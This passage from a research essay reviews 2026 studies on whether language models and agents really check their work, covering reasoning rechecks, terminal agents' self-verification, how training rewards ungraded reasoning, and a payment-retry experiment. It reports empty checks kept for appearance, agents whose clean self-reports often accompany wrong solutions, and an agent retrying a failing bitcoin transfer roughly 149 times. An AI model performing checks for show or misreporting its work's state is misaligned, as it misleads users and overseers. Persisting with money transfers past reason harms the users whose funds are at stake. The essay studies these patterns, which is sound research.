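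Long and colleagues also interrupted three models' rechecks by inserting a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. Interrupting every recheck shortened the reasoning by 11 to 13 percent and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of the rechecks were evidently useful, although the inserted sentence could also have lowered accuracy by presenting a wrong result as settled. When they interrupted only the kinds of recheck that had rarely found errors before, the reasoning was still 8 to 9 percent shorter, and average accuracy rose or fell by less than one percentage point.

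The timing of a check seems to matter. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, analysed 1,260 responses to problems in mathematics, science and debate. On average, reasoning models checked a step midway 19.1 times per response and a finished answer 6.1 times. When they explicitly corrected a step midway, the new version was more likely to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which checks of a finished answer mostly restated it. Their own result doesn't measure how often a check leads to a correction, so it is compatible with the high confirmation rate on competition mathematics.

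The clearest figures on missed errors come from agents that can run commands on a computer. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, located the first complete solution in each of an agent's attempts, rebuilt it in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on it. They could then compare the agent's own verdict with the truth. Across ten agents, the averages were as follows:

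- The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5 percent of the time.
- Their checks caught 61.4 percent of the wrong solutions.
- They successfully repaired 49.4 percent of the errors they caught.
- When a check found no problem, the solution was right 51.5 percent of the time.

These averages imply that about 31 of every 100 first solutions were right. Of the 69 wrong ones, the agents would catch about 42 by checking and repair about 21. A clean check therefore raises the chance that a solution is right from about 31 to 52 percent, so even when an agent honestly reports that its check found no errors, the solution would still be wrong almost half the time.

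The agents' work after their first complete solution raised accuracy by an average of 25.4 points. The official tests scored only the final state of the computer, so an agent could not raise its score just by appearing to check its work. This is strong evidence that models do useful work outside the final answer, but Luo and colleagues did not vary the stakes.

Repeating their procedure with prompts that mention stakes would be a good test of whether such prompts improve the work. Agents already check almost every solution, so mentioning stakes could hardly make them check more often. If it improved their work, they should catch and repair a larger share of their errors. If it only made them look more careful, they might describe their checks at greater length but miss just as many errors.

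### Why ungraded text can still be rewarded

Comparing hidden and visible text has a serious weakness as a test of learned display. Training that scores only the final answer also changes the reasoning that led to it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, describe a common method in which a model attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt receives a reward r, and training compares it with the rest of the group:

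A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes every token in an attempt, including those in the reasoning, more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for the right attempts and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If a right attempt includes the words "let me check", training reinforces them using the same A as for the calculation that solved the problem.

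Checks that help a model reach right answers therefore become more common, but empty checks can persist too. If attempts with an empty check are right as often as attempts without one, training's pushes for and against the habit cancel out on average, so training does little to remove it.

The same calculation applies when the reward comes from a reward model that is given only the visible answer. Suppose a model's hidden reasoning includes "The user's job depends on this, so I should add caveats and a summary", and the resulting answer scores well. Training will make that reasoning more likely, even though it was never graded. The hidden reasoning would then be longer after a prompt that mentions stakes, but the added text would be about presentation.

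The length of a model's reasoning can also understate how carefully it checks its work. Chen and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge whether their own solutions were right. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge solved 38.4 percent of problems, compared with 38.9 percent for the one trained to solve them, but used about a quarter as many tokens. They attribute the shorter responses to better checking, which lets a model skip redundant checks. If stakes wording made a model check more effectively, its hidden reasoning might get shorter.

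Learning to solve problems also doesn't guarantee better checking. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training to solve problems barely changed accuracy at judging another model's solutions, which went from 45.6 to 46.0 percent, while training to judge raised it to 62.3 percent. In the 7-billion-parameter model, however, training to solve raised judging accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge.

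### Persistence

An agent can also put in more effort by trying for longer. In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient. The payment tool always returned an error. The researchers ran each combination of model and recipient 50 times and counted how many times the model tried to send the money before giving up.

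All three models tried harder for some recipients than for others. Each model's average number of attempts for a recipient correlated with how much it said it liked a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini. With about 15 recipients, only Claude's correlation is clearly distinguishable from zero. Gemini's is also approximate because the researchers stopped 12.5 percent of its runs after 300 turns.

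This is the best evidence here that an outcome can affect effort where training was unlikely to reward looking careful. It fits the idea that a model represents the outcome described in a prompt and acts on it. But liking a recipient can't be the whole explanation, because Claude and Gemini tried most often when they could choose the recipient themselves, and less often when the user named one they tended to choose.

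Reluctance to send money to some recipients could also produce the pattern. All three models refused to send money to a charity linked to Hamas, and GPT-5.5 usually refused to fund American political parties and campaigns. Betley and colleagues removed outright refusals from the counts, but a model with milder objections might agree to the transfer and then use the first few errors as a reason to stop. The low counts would then reflect caution about some recipients rather than extra effort for the others.

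Preferences have had much less effect on the quality of work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, promising models outcomes they ranked highly did not improve their writing. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five leading models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations, then gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages. The prompt said that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to one of the recipients. The models' preferences had mixed and very small effects on their accuracy.

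On the larger set of 9,427 questions, two models were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no reliable pattern. For the model with the strongest relationship, the correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for the most preferred. The correlation can be high despite this small difference because it measures how consistent the pattern is, not how large.

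Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so these questions left little room for extra hidden work. They also tested longer tasks that required tools, including 16 computer security challenges, and found no significant effect of preferences, though they warn that these tests could have missed small effects. One control prompt mentioned personal stakes, with a user who needed the prize money to support a family, but they used it as a baseline for the donation prompts, not to test stakes wording.

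These results can be reconciled if preferences affect when a model gives up more than how well it works. A reading question has a right answer, and Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may push models to find it regardless of who benefits. When a payment keeps failing, there is no right answer to find, so the model has to decide when to stop trying. Stakes wording might matter more for such decisions. For instance, agents in the command-line tests failed to fix half of the errors they detected, and an agent that kept working might fix some of these.

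More attempts don't always mean more care, though. In one run, Claude tried the payment three times, waiting longer before each retry. It then stopped, reported that no money had left the wallet and asked the user what to do. When Gemini could choose the recipient, 68 percent of its runs reached the limit of 300 turns, after about 149 attempts to send the money. Most people would probably rather trust their money to an agent that stopped and asked.
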